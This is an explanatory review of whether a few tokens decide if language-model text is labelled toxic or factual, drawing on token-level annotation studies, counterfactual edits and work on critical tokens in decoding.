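# Do a few tokens decide whether a language model's output is judged factual or harmful?

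## The claim that a few tokens decide the label

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A person or program, here called the judge, often then gives the text a label, such as toxic or non-toxic, or true or false. *COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study of offensive posts on Chinese social media, used four kinds of judge: 17 human annotators, a classifier trained on labelled posts, a language model prompted to say whether a post was offensive, and a rule that flagged any text containing one of 14,000 sensitive words. Researchers who wanted automatic toxicity scores have mostly used Perspective API, a free online service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for such measurement. The service shuts down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement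 and Transition Period*.

*Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab, 2024) defines critical tokens as a small number of tokens in a response with a "disproportionately large influence" on the category the response falls into. In the paper's first example, a couple of profane words often determine whether a sentence counts as profane, and removing or changing them can make the sentence a normal one. The paper then applies the idea to factual answers, where the critical tokens are numbers, dates, names of people and places, and short phrases that describe facts, natural phenomena or laws. For instance, an answer to a question about a mountain must give the height and the name of the location almost exactly right, or a reader will think the answer is wrong.

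The claim has more support for profanity than for factual answers. For profanity, Jin and colleagues cite two studies of Chinese text, COLD and SAFECONV (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023). SAFECONV shares four of its six authors with the 2024 paper. Zhang and colleagues hid marked words from a classifier and found that its labels changed, but the main text of COLD reports no test of removing words. For factual answers, Jin and colleagues offer only the mountain example.

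The definition also shifts within the paper. In the introduction, critical tokens are those for which randomness in the model's choice is undesirable and may harm factuality. In the conclusion they are tokens that generally tolerate no variation under some evaluation criterion. Neither is the same as having a large influence on a label. The birth year in a long biography tolerates no variation, yet a reader may still call a biography with one wrong year broadly accurate. Jin and colleagues are frank about this: they call their definition "very narrow and practical" and ask for a more rigorous one. They needed something that would tell a decoding program when to hand a token over to another model, and for that purpose a list of word types may do. (A Llama 2 model, asked to pick such words out of answers, marked about 11 per cent of the tokens, without any check that those tokens swayed a judge.)

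### Making the claim testable

Suppose a judge *J* labels a response of *n* tokens. Let *S* be the smallest set of tokens whose replacement changes the label when every other token stays the same. The fraction |*S*|/*n* measures how few tokens it takes to change the label. We can test whether the tokens in *S* have disproportionate influence by replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere in the response and counting how often the label changes. If it changes about as often as when we replace *S*, the tokens in *S* don't have disproportionate influence.

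*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls this search problem "minimum change required" and proves that it is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. In practice researchers search by trial, and any set they find may be larger than the smallest one. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) reports the share of texts for which its search finds an edit that produces the intended new label, and the size of that edit in inserted, deleted or substituted words. Asking a language model for the smallest edit is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this on tables of incomes, house prices and heart-disease records. The models usually proposed a change that altered the decision,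 but even when the prompt asked for a minimal change, no model found the smallest one more than 32 per cent of the time.

"Decide the label" can mean that changing *S* flips the label, or that *S* on its own is enough to keep it whatever the rest of the text becomes. These come apart easily. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, use the sentence "I hate women". For a good judge of hate speech the word "women" is close to necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It is nowhere near sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hateful. They turn both ideas into probabilities over *c*, a variant of the original sentence, where *y* is the original label:

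- necessity: the chance that replacing the token in *c* changes the label, given that *c* contains the token and has label *y*;
- sufficiency: the chance that putting the token into *c* produces label *y*, given that *c* lacks the token and has a different label.

How a word is replaced matters as much as which word is replaced. Deleting it can leave a broken sentence unlike the classifier's training data, so the label may change only because the sentence is odd. Balkır and colleagues therefore fill the gap with fluent text from a language model, which they trained only on neutral sentences. A model also trained on abusive sentences might generate new abuse around the word "women", making the word look sufficient for the label when the abuse had caused it.

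Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. For those, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of tokens sufficient if the average score stays within a chosen margin of the original while everything outside the set varies. *What made you do this?* (2018) looks for the smallest part of an input that keeps the score above a threshold, and its method returns nothing if an average input would have received the same decision. That restriction makes sense because most sentences are acceptable, so no particular word in "I would like some coffee" makes it acceptable. The claim that a few tokens decide the label fits labels like "toxic" better, because something in the text has to justify them.

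Jin and colleagues name the types of word in advance, so their claim also implies that *S* can be picked out by word type before running the judge. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) contains a small test of this. It labels 65 of 2,671 words as offensive, a judgement made without seeing how an automatic scorer had rated template sentences containing them. Templates filled with the offensive words had an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the rest. So word type predicted a good deal, but only 54 per cent of the offensive words pushed even one template above 0.5.

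### Two sentences, counted

The sentence "You are a fool to lend him money before the holidays" has eleven tokens if each word counts as one. If "saint" replaces "fool", a reader who called the sentence rude will probably stop doing so, so *S* has one member and |*S*|/*n* is 1/11, about 9 per cent. The comparison with other words also supports the claim, since the sentence stays just as rude with "her" for "him", "tools" for "money" or "weekend" for "holidays". Anyone listing insults beforehand would have included "fool", which is also the word Zhang and colleagues use to introduce unsafe spans. The claim is weakest on sufficiency. "Nobody ever took her for a fool" contains the word but is polite, so a careful reader needs at least the four tokens "You are a fool" to call the original sentence rude, while a judge that relies on a word list needs only "fool".

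When a sentence contains several insults, more tokens can be needed to change its label. In "You are a stupid, lazy fool", replacing any one of the three insults leaves the other two, so *S* grows to three. *Responsibility and blame*, a work on the logic of causation, gives a cause responsibility 1/(*N*+1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. A voter in an 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five other votes must change first. Each of the three insults gets 1/3, because the other two must be replaced first. The claim that a few tokens decide the label therefore fits a civil text with one bad word much better than a text full of insults.

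Every word in "Everest is 8,849 metres high" has some replacement that makes the sentence false, such as "Kilimanjaro" for "Everest", "isn't" for "is", "6,849" for "8,849", "feet" for "metres" or "wide" for "high". Counting only the number as critical gives |*S*|/*n* = 1/5, but the comparison fails because the number is no more critical than the other words.

It is harder to make a false sentence true than to make a true one false. "Everest is 8,611 metres high" stays false under nearly any change, though correcting the number makes it true, and so does replacing "Everest" with "K2", which is 8,611 metres high. A result on factual text therefore means little until one knows whether the experimenters were making true sentences false or false sentences true. The example also shows that the question of which token was responsible can have more than one answer. *The Struggles of Feature-Based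 Explanations* (2020) makes the same point about sufficient sets, with a text in which "Tastes" and "good" are enough for the prediction, and so are "Tastes" and "refreshing".

Many models split "8,849" into several tokens, so *S* can shrink from a whole word to a single digit. Changing the last digit to 8 gives 8,848 metres, the figure that most atlases printed for decades. A string-matching judge looking for "8,849" would reject that figure, but many people would accept it.

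### The trouble with "not"

Inserting "not" reverses the truth of almost any statement, as in "Everest is not 8,849 metres high". It also turns "You are a fool" from an insult into a harmless sentence. If the claim were only that some small edit flips the label, it would be true of practically every sentence, and we would learn nothing from it about names, numbers or swear words. The test above covers only tokens already in the response, but that restriction does little to solve the problem, because replacing "is" with "isn't" has the same effect as inserting "not".

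The claim is trivial unless a rule fixed beforehand limits which replacements are allowed. Suppose a number can be replaced only by another number, a name only by another name, and a verb only by another verb of the same polarity. Then changing "is" to "remains" keeps the sentence about Everest true, while changing the height or the name still makes it false. Under such a rule, the word types that Jin and colleagues list begin to stand out, and how much they stand out is an empirical question.

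The list still has gaps. In a sentence that already contains "not", that word affects whether the sentence is true as much as a date would, but it is neither a name nor a number. It could count as a short phrase that describes facts, but almost any part of a factual answer fits that category, so a claim that includes it would fit any result. The interesting version of the claim is therefore the narrow one about names, dates and numbers.

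### What the judge is judging

Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and lists separate scores for profanity, insults and threats. Harmful text is a broader category that includes polite advice to swallow a dangerous dose of something, and whether text is harmful often depends on what came before it. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset built around chatbot replies that are unsafe only in context. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks whether there is anything delicious to eat, and the chatbot recommends cockroaches. Replacing "cockroaches" with "dumplings" makes the reply harmless, so a single token flips the label. Yet "cockroaches" is not offensive, is not evidence of harm by itself, and would not appear on a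 list of harmful words. Evidence that a few tokens decide whether text is profane does not automatically apply to harm, and Zhang and colleagues note that in context-dependent cases the unsafe part is usually a whole clause or sentence.

A judge's label can also be wrong. Jin and colleagues score two of their three sets of factual questions by checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response, so "Everest is not 8,849 metres high" passes even though "not" makes it false. Deng and colleagues found the opposite error in a commercial filter from Baidu, which flagged a sentence of praise because it contained a swear word. People's explanations of a label can't replace testing the judge. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that necessity and sufficiency scores depend on the model under test, so the words that people mark as the reason for a label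 may score badly on both.

### One label or many claims

For long answers a single true-or-false label is a blunt instrument. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which a prime minister announces a stimulus and unemployment falls to 3.8 per cent: two claims, and either could be wrong without the other. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 such atomic claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. Their remedy is to split a response into atomic claims, check each against a source such as Wikipedia, and report

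score = supported claims ÷ all claims,

averaged over the responses in which the model gave an answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and the same three assumptions: that support is beyond debate, that all claims weigh the same, and that the source does not contradict itself. The splitting seems to work well enough. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the response, plus 13 that made no sense out of context.

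This choice of scoring changes how critical a token can be. The ChatGPT biographies held about 35 claims each. Under a strict rule that one false claim makes the whole response false, a single wrong date is enough to make an otherwise correct biography count as false. Under the atomic score, the same error lowers the score by about three percentage points, while changing the person's name makes nearly all 35 claims false. So a name and a date may both be "critical" in Jin and colleagues' sense but differ thirtyfold in their effect on the atomic score.

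Min and colleagues are careful to say "supported" rather than "true". They examined a small sample of 30 claims from the search engine PerplexityAI that had been marked as unsupported. Three were annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. Ten had the kind of error Jin and colleagues have in mind, where single words contradict a sentence in Wikipedia. For example, one claim dated a citizenship ceremony to 2023, but it took place in 2020.

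### Tokens that steer

A token can strongly affect an answer without being the part that is judged factual or harmful. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token, substituted other likely tokens, and had the model continue from each one many times. At some points the final answer changed abruptly, and they call the tokens at these points forking tokens. For example, a model asked for the British head of state names Queen Elizabeth if it has first written "The current year is 2021", but King Charles if it has written 2024. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, uses the term "pivotal tokens" for much the same thing and identifies them by a sharp change in the probability that the solution will be correct.

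Confusingly, *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), also from Tencent AI Lab, uses the term "critical tokens" for steering tokens in wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 64 continuations from each token and looked for the first token after which no continuation reached the correct answer and the chances never recovered. In one case it was "owed", where "paid" would have kept the solution on course. These tokens usually differed from the ones people had marked as the error, in 65 of 100 solutions to the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 87 of 100 from the harder MATH500 set.

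The tokens that steer a model's reasoning also tend to be different types of word from those that make an answer false. *HTPO* (2026) finds that a model is least certain of its next token at connectives such as "however" and "therefore", and links those tokens to the direction of its reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training models on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest uncertainty gave reasoning results as good as or better than training on all tokens. In three worked examples in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), the solution goes wrong at a comma, a full stop and the word "The", none of which would make an answer false by itself.

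The two kinds of influence call for different experiments. To find which tokens carry a label, one edits a finished text and holds the rest fixed. Finding which tokens steer the text requires changing a token and letting the model rewrite everything after it. If one corrects 2021 to 2024 in the finished answer about the head of state, the answer still names Queen Elizabeth and is still wrong. Jin and colleagues' decoding method replaces tokens while the model is writing, so its answers could improve because the new names and numbers are more accurate, because they lead the model to write a better continuation, or both.

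## Which words people mark as toxic or as false

Researchers have studied which words make a text toxic or false by asking people to highlight those words and counting them. In SAFECONV, Zhang and colleagues collected such highlights for chatbot replies. Most of the English data on toxicity comes from news comments and social media posts, while the early data on factual errors comes from machine-written summaries of news articles.

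### Toxic comments

*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried to find the words that make a comment toxic. It was part of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing. The comments came from Civil Comments, a start-up that moderated publishers' comment sections until it shut down in 2017. The organisers used only comments that a majority of at least three raters had already called toxic. Up to seven new raters per comment then highlighted each toxic sequence of words. Raters who thought that the comment was not toxic, or that all of it should be highlighted, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. In the final data, a character counts as toxic if most of the comment's raters highlighted it.

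The raters agreed moderately well. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.61 on a first batch of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on batches of up to 1,000. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Annotators marked only a small share of the text as toxic. The average training comment is 205 characters long and has 1.39 toxic spans of 13 characters each, or about 9 per cent of the text. The 2,000 test comments average 186 characters, with 0.92 spans of 8 characters, or about 4 per cent. Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found an average span of 2.3 words in comments of 35 words, although one span was 176 words long. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, give a higher average share of 13.2 per cent, probably because they calculated the share for each comment before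 averaging. This method gives a short comment such as "Youre an idiot.", a third of which is toxic, as much weight as a long one.

People also highlight the same words repeatedly. Most spans in the training comments are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times. One team used this pattern to build a list of words that were frequent inside the training spans and rare outside them. The competition scored entries by F1, which combines the share of toxic characters that a system finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Random guessing scored 12.22 and the word list scored 64.98. The winning combination of three neural networks, which could also use the rest of the comment, scored 70.83, less than six points above the word list.

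The list worked so well because its makers had seen what people highlighted in similar comments, so its score is weaker support than it seems for the claim that word type picks out the critical tokens in advance. The best list drawn entirely from other sources scored 50.98. Salemi and colleagues scored 33 with a ready-made list of 1,616 hate words, compared with 17 for labelling words at random.

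### Comments with nothing highlighted

By Schouten and colleagues' count, about 6 per cent of the training comments and 20 per cent of the test comments have no toxic span. These comments may not be a good measure of implicit toxicity, the kind that needs no offensive word. Pavlopoulos and colleagues say that some comments are toxic without any obvious toxic span, but all three unmarked comments they print contain open insults, including "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove."

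A comment can end up empty in at least two other ways. Its raters may have ticked the box for a comment that is toxic throughout, or they may have highlighted different words, so that no character had a majority. The published spans don't distinguish these cases, so the number of comments with implicit toxicity is unknown.

The competing systems also lost points on empty comments. A system that highlights anything in an empty comment scores zero for it, so a system that highlights something in every comment can't score more than about 80. Many of the entries did this.

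Some of the highlights are mistakes. Salemi and colleagues found a comment calling some people liars and thugs in which the highlighted toxic span was "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing". Schouten and colleagues examined a sample of comments on which automatic methods had disagreed with the human spans, and thought the human spans were doubtful in 23.5 per cent of the errors. The rate across the whole dataset is presumably lower, because the sample included only disputed cases.

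### Hate speech on Twitter and Gab

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority labeled hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words that could justify the label. Some of these people had not chosen that label themselves, so they were highlighting reasons for someone else's judgment.

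These annotators highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post. The average post in the dataset has 23.4 tokens, so they highlighted nearly a quarter, a far larger share than in the news comments. Schouten and colleagues report 15.7 per cent for the same dataset. They kept only tokens that a majority of annotators had highlighted, which may explain part of the difference.

A few words recur often here as well. The three most common content words in the highlights for hate speech occur in 30 per cent of the hateful posts, and the top three for offensive speech occur in 47 per cent of the offensive posts. Most of the six are slurs or insults, but "moslems" and "white" are not insults by themselves. People seem to highlight the target of the abuse along with the abuse, much as Balkır and colleagues would expect from their example "I hate women", or to highlight half of a phrase like "white trash".

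Mathew and colleagues collected posts by searching for words from a list merged from three earlier studies of hate speech, so politely worded hatred had little chance of entering the dataset. This method partly explains the high share of posts with a familiar slur.

Annotators agree on which words to highlight roughly as well as they agree on how to label the whole text, though in HateXplain they don't agree very well on either. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement on HateXplain as Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the labels. On a Portuguese dataset, where two experts only had to decide whether a comment was offensive, the figures are 0.62 for the highlights and 0.75 for the labels.

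HateXplain's labels are sometimes questionable. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new classifier had contradicted the human label. They judged the label problematic in 335 of them, or 17 per cent of the 1,922 posts in the test sample. The highlights in those posts justify labels that may be wrong. *X-MuTeST* (2026) has since added word-level highlights for Hindi and Telugu, which had none, and for more English posts.

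Schouten and colleagues tested whether people mark the same words as toxic on different platforms. They built a word list from each dataset's highlights and tried it on both datasets. The list from HateXplain scored 64.7 on HateXplain's toxic posts but 13.6 on the news comments. The list from the news comments scored 59.8 on the news comments but 24.6 on HateXplain. BERT, a neural language model that they trained on the highlights, also scored much lower across platforms (falling from 74.9 to 42.7 on HateXplain, and from 64.4 to 25.7 on the news comments). General dictionaries of abusive words gave the best results across platforms, at 47.4 and 46.1. People mark only a few words within a single post, but a list of those words works poorly on another platform.

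### Kinds of factual error

A reader can suspect a toxic word such as "idiot" without reading the rest of the sentence, but usually can't spot a false word that way. "2019" is right in one answer and wrong in another, so the reader has to compare it with a source. A word list therefore couldn't work for falsehood as the list of "stupid" and "idiot" did for the news comments.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, asked crowd workers to compare machine-written summaries with the original news articles. The 2,250 summaries came from nine systems that predate chatbots. Three people read each sentence, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose the kind of error. They classified sentences rather than highlighting words, but the categories give a good deal of information about which words were wrong. Sixty per cent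 of the summaries contained an error. The table gives the share of these faulty summaries with each kind of error. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one summary can have several kinds. The examples come from an article about the approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019.

| Kind of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity (who or what) | "COVID-19" in place of "Ebola" | 36% |
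| Not in the article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 27% |
| Circumstance (time, place, manner) | "2014" in place of "2019" | 13% |
| Grammar so bad that the sentence means nothing | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" | 12% |
| Predicate (what happened) | "rejected" in place of "approved" | 10% |
| Reference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | 10% |
| Link between statements | human trials come before the sequencing of the virus's DNA | 3% |

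Names, dates and numbers, the word types on Jin and colleagues' list, fall mainly under entity and circumstance errors. These errors are the largest group, though not overwhelmingly so, and not all of them involve a wrong name. Pagnoni and colleagues count it as an entity error when a summary swaps who did something with whom it was done to, even though both names are correct. The error in the last row of the table is similar, since every step is in the article but the summary puts them in the wrong order.

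Replacing a word cannot correct an invented statement. If the article never mentions China, for example, the only way to fix a sentence about China is to delete it. But some statements in this category are accurate except for one unsupported name, so not all of the 27 per cent are entirely invented.

The mix of error types also changed as systems improved. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, entity errors appeared in 46 per cent of the faulty summaries by an early neural system, and reference errors in 15 per cent. For BART, a later system pretrained on large amounts of text, the figures were 25 and 33 per cent. BART made far fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them were in the connections between sentences.

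Crowd workers agreed more on whether a sentence was factual than on what kind of error it contained. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.58 on the first question and 0.39 on the second. The second figure covers only sentences that all three workers had judged wrong.

### Errors that sit between words

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted errors by hand in two ways. They separated errors about entities (names, quantities and dates) from errors about events and errors in other noun phrases. They also separated extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the article, from intrinsic errors, which misrepresent information that is. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) later found that most of the categories in earlier work fit a similar grid, in which each error is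 either extrinsic or intrinsic and occurs in either a noun phrase or a predicate.

The results depended heavily on the kind of summary. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 60 per cent of BART's errors were extrinsic. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 14 per cent of the summaries had errors, and most of these were intrinsic errors about events, which arose when a system shortened a sentence or merged two. According to one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands". The correct version, "at the hospital after a trip to the U.S. Virgin Islands", adds six words and removes none. An annotator asked to highlight the error has to mark words that are present, although the error is that words are missing.

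*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) defines an error as intrinsic when its words come from the dialogue being summarized. Such errors fit poorly with the idea of a false token, because the dialogue supports each word but not the combination.

Goyal and Durrett judged pairs of words. Their program takes each grammatical link in a summary, such as the one between a verb and its object, and decides whether the article supports it. In one example about an arrest and a run of seven games, the link between "seven" and "games" is right but the link between "games" and "arrested" is wrong, so the same word can be right in one relation and wrong in another. They derived the link labels from 2,000 examples in which people had highlighted unsupported words. A model trained on these links was right about 78.7 per cent of the time, where 50 would be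 chance, compared with 65.6 per cent for a model trained on the same examples with one label per summary. The highlights evidently contain information that a single label leaves out.

### How many words are wrong

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, counted unsupported tokens in two collections of summaries that people had annotated token by token, Goyal and Durrett's own and CLIFF. Unsupported tokens made up 8.8 per cent of the tokens in Goyal and Durrett's XSum summaries. In CLIFF, they made up 24.5 per cent of the tokens in the XSum summaries and 1.7 per cent in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

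These figures aren't directly comparable with those for toxicity, because every news comment in the competition was toxic, while many of the summaries had no errors. Dividing each figure by the share of summaries with errors gives a rough estimate for those summaries alone.

| Texts | Average length | Share marked | Amount marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, training set (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 205 characters | 9% | about 3 words |
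| Toxic comments, test set (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 186 characters | 4% | 1 or 2 words |
| Hateful and offensive posts (Mathew and colleagues) | 23 tokens | 23% | 5.5 tokens |
| Faulty XSum summaries (Goyal and Durrett) | 17 tokens | 17% | about 3 tokens |
| Faulty XSum summaries (CLIFF) | 13 tokens | 35% | 4 or 5 tokens |
| Faulty CNN and Daily Mail summaries (CLIFF) | 32 tokens | 11% | 3 or 4 tokens |

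The share of words marked varies almost ninefold, from 4 to 35 per cent, and much of that variation comes from the length of the text. The number of marked words varies less. By this crude count, people mark a few words for a factual error, much as they do for an insult, and a few words make up a large share of a short text. The two XSum rows also differ by a factor of two on the same type of summary. Kamoi and colleagues attribute such differences to different annotation methods and different summarising systems, so no single row is very reliable.

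In their data, about 26 per cent of the unsupported tokens lay outside names and noun phrases, with a range of 24.5 to 28.9 per cent across the three sets of summaries. A program that checks only names and noun phrases would therefore miss about a quarter of them. Jin and colleagues' list of names, dates and numbers is narrower still, since it leaves out noun phrases such as "a rare find".

### Answers from chatbots

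One-sentence news summaries are a special case, and researchers have since studied the longer texts that chatbots write. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer questions from web passages, describe restaurants from business records, and summarise news articles. Two annotators read each of the 17,790 responses and highlighted everything that its source contradicted or did not support. The responses averaged 131 words, and 43 per cent of them contained hallucinations. Those that did had 1.9 highlighted spans on average.

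Niu and colleagues call a span a conflict if it contradicts the source and baseless if the source has nothing to support it. Their typical examples of evident conflict include wrong numbers and misspelt names, the errors that Jin and colleagues had in mind. Models given a source document added baseless information much more often than they contradicted the source, especially when answering questions.

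A span marked "baseless" has no support in the source, but it may still be true. If a response says a restaurant takes credit cards and the record doesn't mention cards, the claim is highlighted even if the restaurant does take them. Niu and colleagues attach a separate mark to spans that may be true. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), cites earlier work on summaries which found that more than half of the entities missing from the source were correct. Counting highlighted words in this kind of study therefore overstates how many words are false.

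The annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8 per cent of cases and on the spans in 78.8 per cent. Programs had more trouble locating hallucinations than detecting them. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 63.4 for whole responses and 28.3 for the highlighted characters. A smaller model that Niu and colleagues trained on the human highlights reached 78.7 and 52.7, which is still a gap of 26 points. Both detectors are now old.

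*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduced FAVA, a model that looks up documents, marks the errors in a text by type and corrects them where it can. Its six types are entity, relation, contradictory, invented, subjective and unverifiable. *PFME* (2024) argues that the criteria for the last three are unclear. It also makes a distinction relevant to critical tokens, between false statements that can be corrected by changing a small part of the sentence and those that can't, which include everything unverifiable. A wrong name or relation can usually be corrected with such a change, but an invented event can't.

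A later SemEval competition covered 14 languages and 38 models. For this task, known as Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, wrote questions that a Wikipedia page could answer with a number, a place, a name or something equally definite. They had models answer, and picked out answers that seemed to contain errors. Annotators then highlighted the unsupported parts. The organisers measured agreement in each answer as

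agreement = (|*C*₁| + … + |*C*ₙ|) ÷ (*n* × |*C*|),

where *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets of characters that the *n* annotators highlighted and *C* is the set that at least one of them highlighted. Suppose the answer is "Everest is 8,611 metres high". If one annotator highlights "8,611" and another "8,611 metres", agreement is (5 + 12) ÷ (2 × 12), or 0.71, although both have found the same error. If they highlight entirely different words, agreement is still 0.5, so the measure flatters small groups of annotators.

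On the test answers, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English, Spanish and Chinese had the lowest agreement, partly because more people annotated them, and each extra annotator may highlight characters that nobody else did. When the organisers recalculated with fewer annotators, the figures rose, but some of the difference remained. So readers often disagree about which words are wrong, even when the question has a definite answer. Programs do no better, and a highly ranked entry described in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) overlapped with the majority's highlights by 0.53 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

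Annotators agree more when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *HalluVerse25* (2025), two native speakers compared an original sentence with an edited one and named the type of error. Their kappa was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) repeats the procedure on a larger scale and reports similarly high agreement. Agreement in both is well above the 0.39 for error types in FRANK, but the annotators had the correct sentence beside the wrong one, and planted errors often don't resemble the ones that models make.

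### How the instructions shape the spans

Vázquez and colleagues told their annotators to highlight the minimum number of characters that someone would need to edit or delete to make the answer correct, and encouraged them to be conservative and to prefer content words to function words. This is close to asking for *S*, the smallest label-changing set, except that the annotators worked it out in their heads. The instruction favors short spans, and the questions called for names and numbers, so Mu-SHROOM's highlights can't serve as independent evidence that errors are concentrated in a few such words. Preferring content words also steers annotators away from marking "not" and "isn't", even where one of them is the error.

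The annotation rule can greatly change how many words are marked. In one RAGTruth example, a web page stated that the best pictures from a 3D ultrasound come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model instead recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators highlighted all eleven words. Under Mu-SHROOM's rule, they would have highlighted only "20" and "32".

In the news comments, the box for comments that are toxic throughout has a similar effect. Raters who think every word of a comment is toxic tick the box and contribute no highlighted characters. If every comment without a span was of this sort and had average length, counting these comments as fully toxic would raise the share of toxic characters from 9 to about 15 per cent in the training set and from 4 to about 24 per cent in the test set. Those are upper limits, because disagreement among raters also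 left some comments without a span. But the 4 per cent, which looks like the strongest evidence of concentration in any of these studies, could be mostly a result of the tick box and the majority vote.

### Blame and influence

A highlight shows which words a reader blames for the label. None of these studies changed the highlighted words and asked other readers to label the new text, and for some spans the label would probably stay the same. In the comment "Time to give the opposition weapons and overthrow this jerk", the only span marked toxic is "jerk". Replacing it with "man" removes the only rude word, so a reader judging rudeness might change the label. The comment would still call for an armed uprising, so a reader judging harm would have no reason to change it.

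Pavlopoulos and colleagues also told raters that a comment was toxic and asked which parts made it so. This assumes that particular parts were responsible. A rater who dislikes a comment's whole argument will still tend to look for a word to highlight, and "stupid" is the easiest to find. No one highlighted "stupid" in comments that raters had found acceptable, so the data can't be used to estimate how often the word appears without making a comment toxic.

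A few teams in the 2021 competition trained a classifier to label whole comments and then worked out which words its decision depended on. One team masked tokens in the input to a small neural network and measured how its output changed. The words it found matched the human highlights with an F1 of 38.29, well below the word list's 64.98. The best attempt used a stronger classifier and a more elaborate way of estimating how much each word contributed, and it reached 59.87. Weak classifiers and badly chosen cut-offs must account for some of the shortfall, but the words that sway a classifier are clearly not the same set as the words that people mark as toxic.

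## Deleting and replacing words in toxic text

To find out whether the words people highlight also decide the label, a researcher has to change those words and have a judge label the text again. Zhang and colleagues did this with SAFECONV, one of the two Chinese studies that Jin and colleagues cite for profanity. Two later competitions in rewriting toxic sentences, the first in nine languages and the second in 15, measured how much just deleting the rude words helps.

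### Hiding unsafe words from a classifier

SAFECONV consists of 160,000 exchanges, each with a prompt and a response, taken from two older collections of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. One collection had already been filtered with word lists and a classifier, so its remaining unsafe content is mostly implicit. The other had been through a word filter only, and more of its unsafe content is explicit. Three annotators read each exchange, and a response counts as unsafe if at least one of them objected to it. By that rule, 26,847 responses, or 17 per cent, are unsafe, with an average of 1.1 unsafe spans each. "Unsafe" is broader than "toxic", since it also covers harmful advice, remarks that belittle the speaker, and sensitive topics.

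Zhang and colleagues trained two neural networks on 80 per cent of the data. The checker labels a response as safe or unsafe, and the tagger marks the words that make it unsafe. On a tenth of the data set aside for testing, they then took these steps:

1. The checker picked out the unsafe responses, which came to 1,988.
2. The tagger marked the unsafe spans in those responses.
3. The researchers hid the marked words by setting the checker's attention to them to zero.
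4. The checker labelled the responses again.

This time it labelled 283 of them unsafe, so hiding the words had changed the label in 85.8 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the spans that people had marked, only 67 responses stayed unsafe, a change in 96.7 per cent of cases. Replacing the words with a marker for an unknown word gave nearly the same results. The 85.8 per cent is impressive because the tagger found only 55 per cent of the unsafe spans, and only 58 per cent of what it marked was correct.

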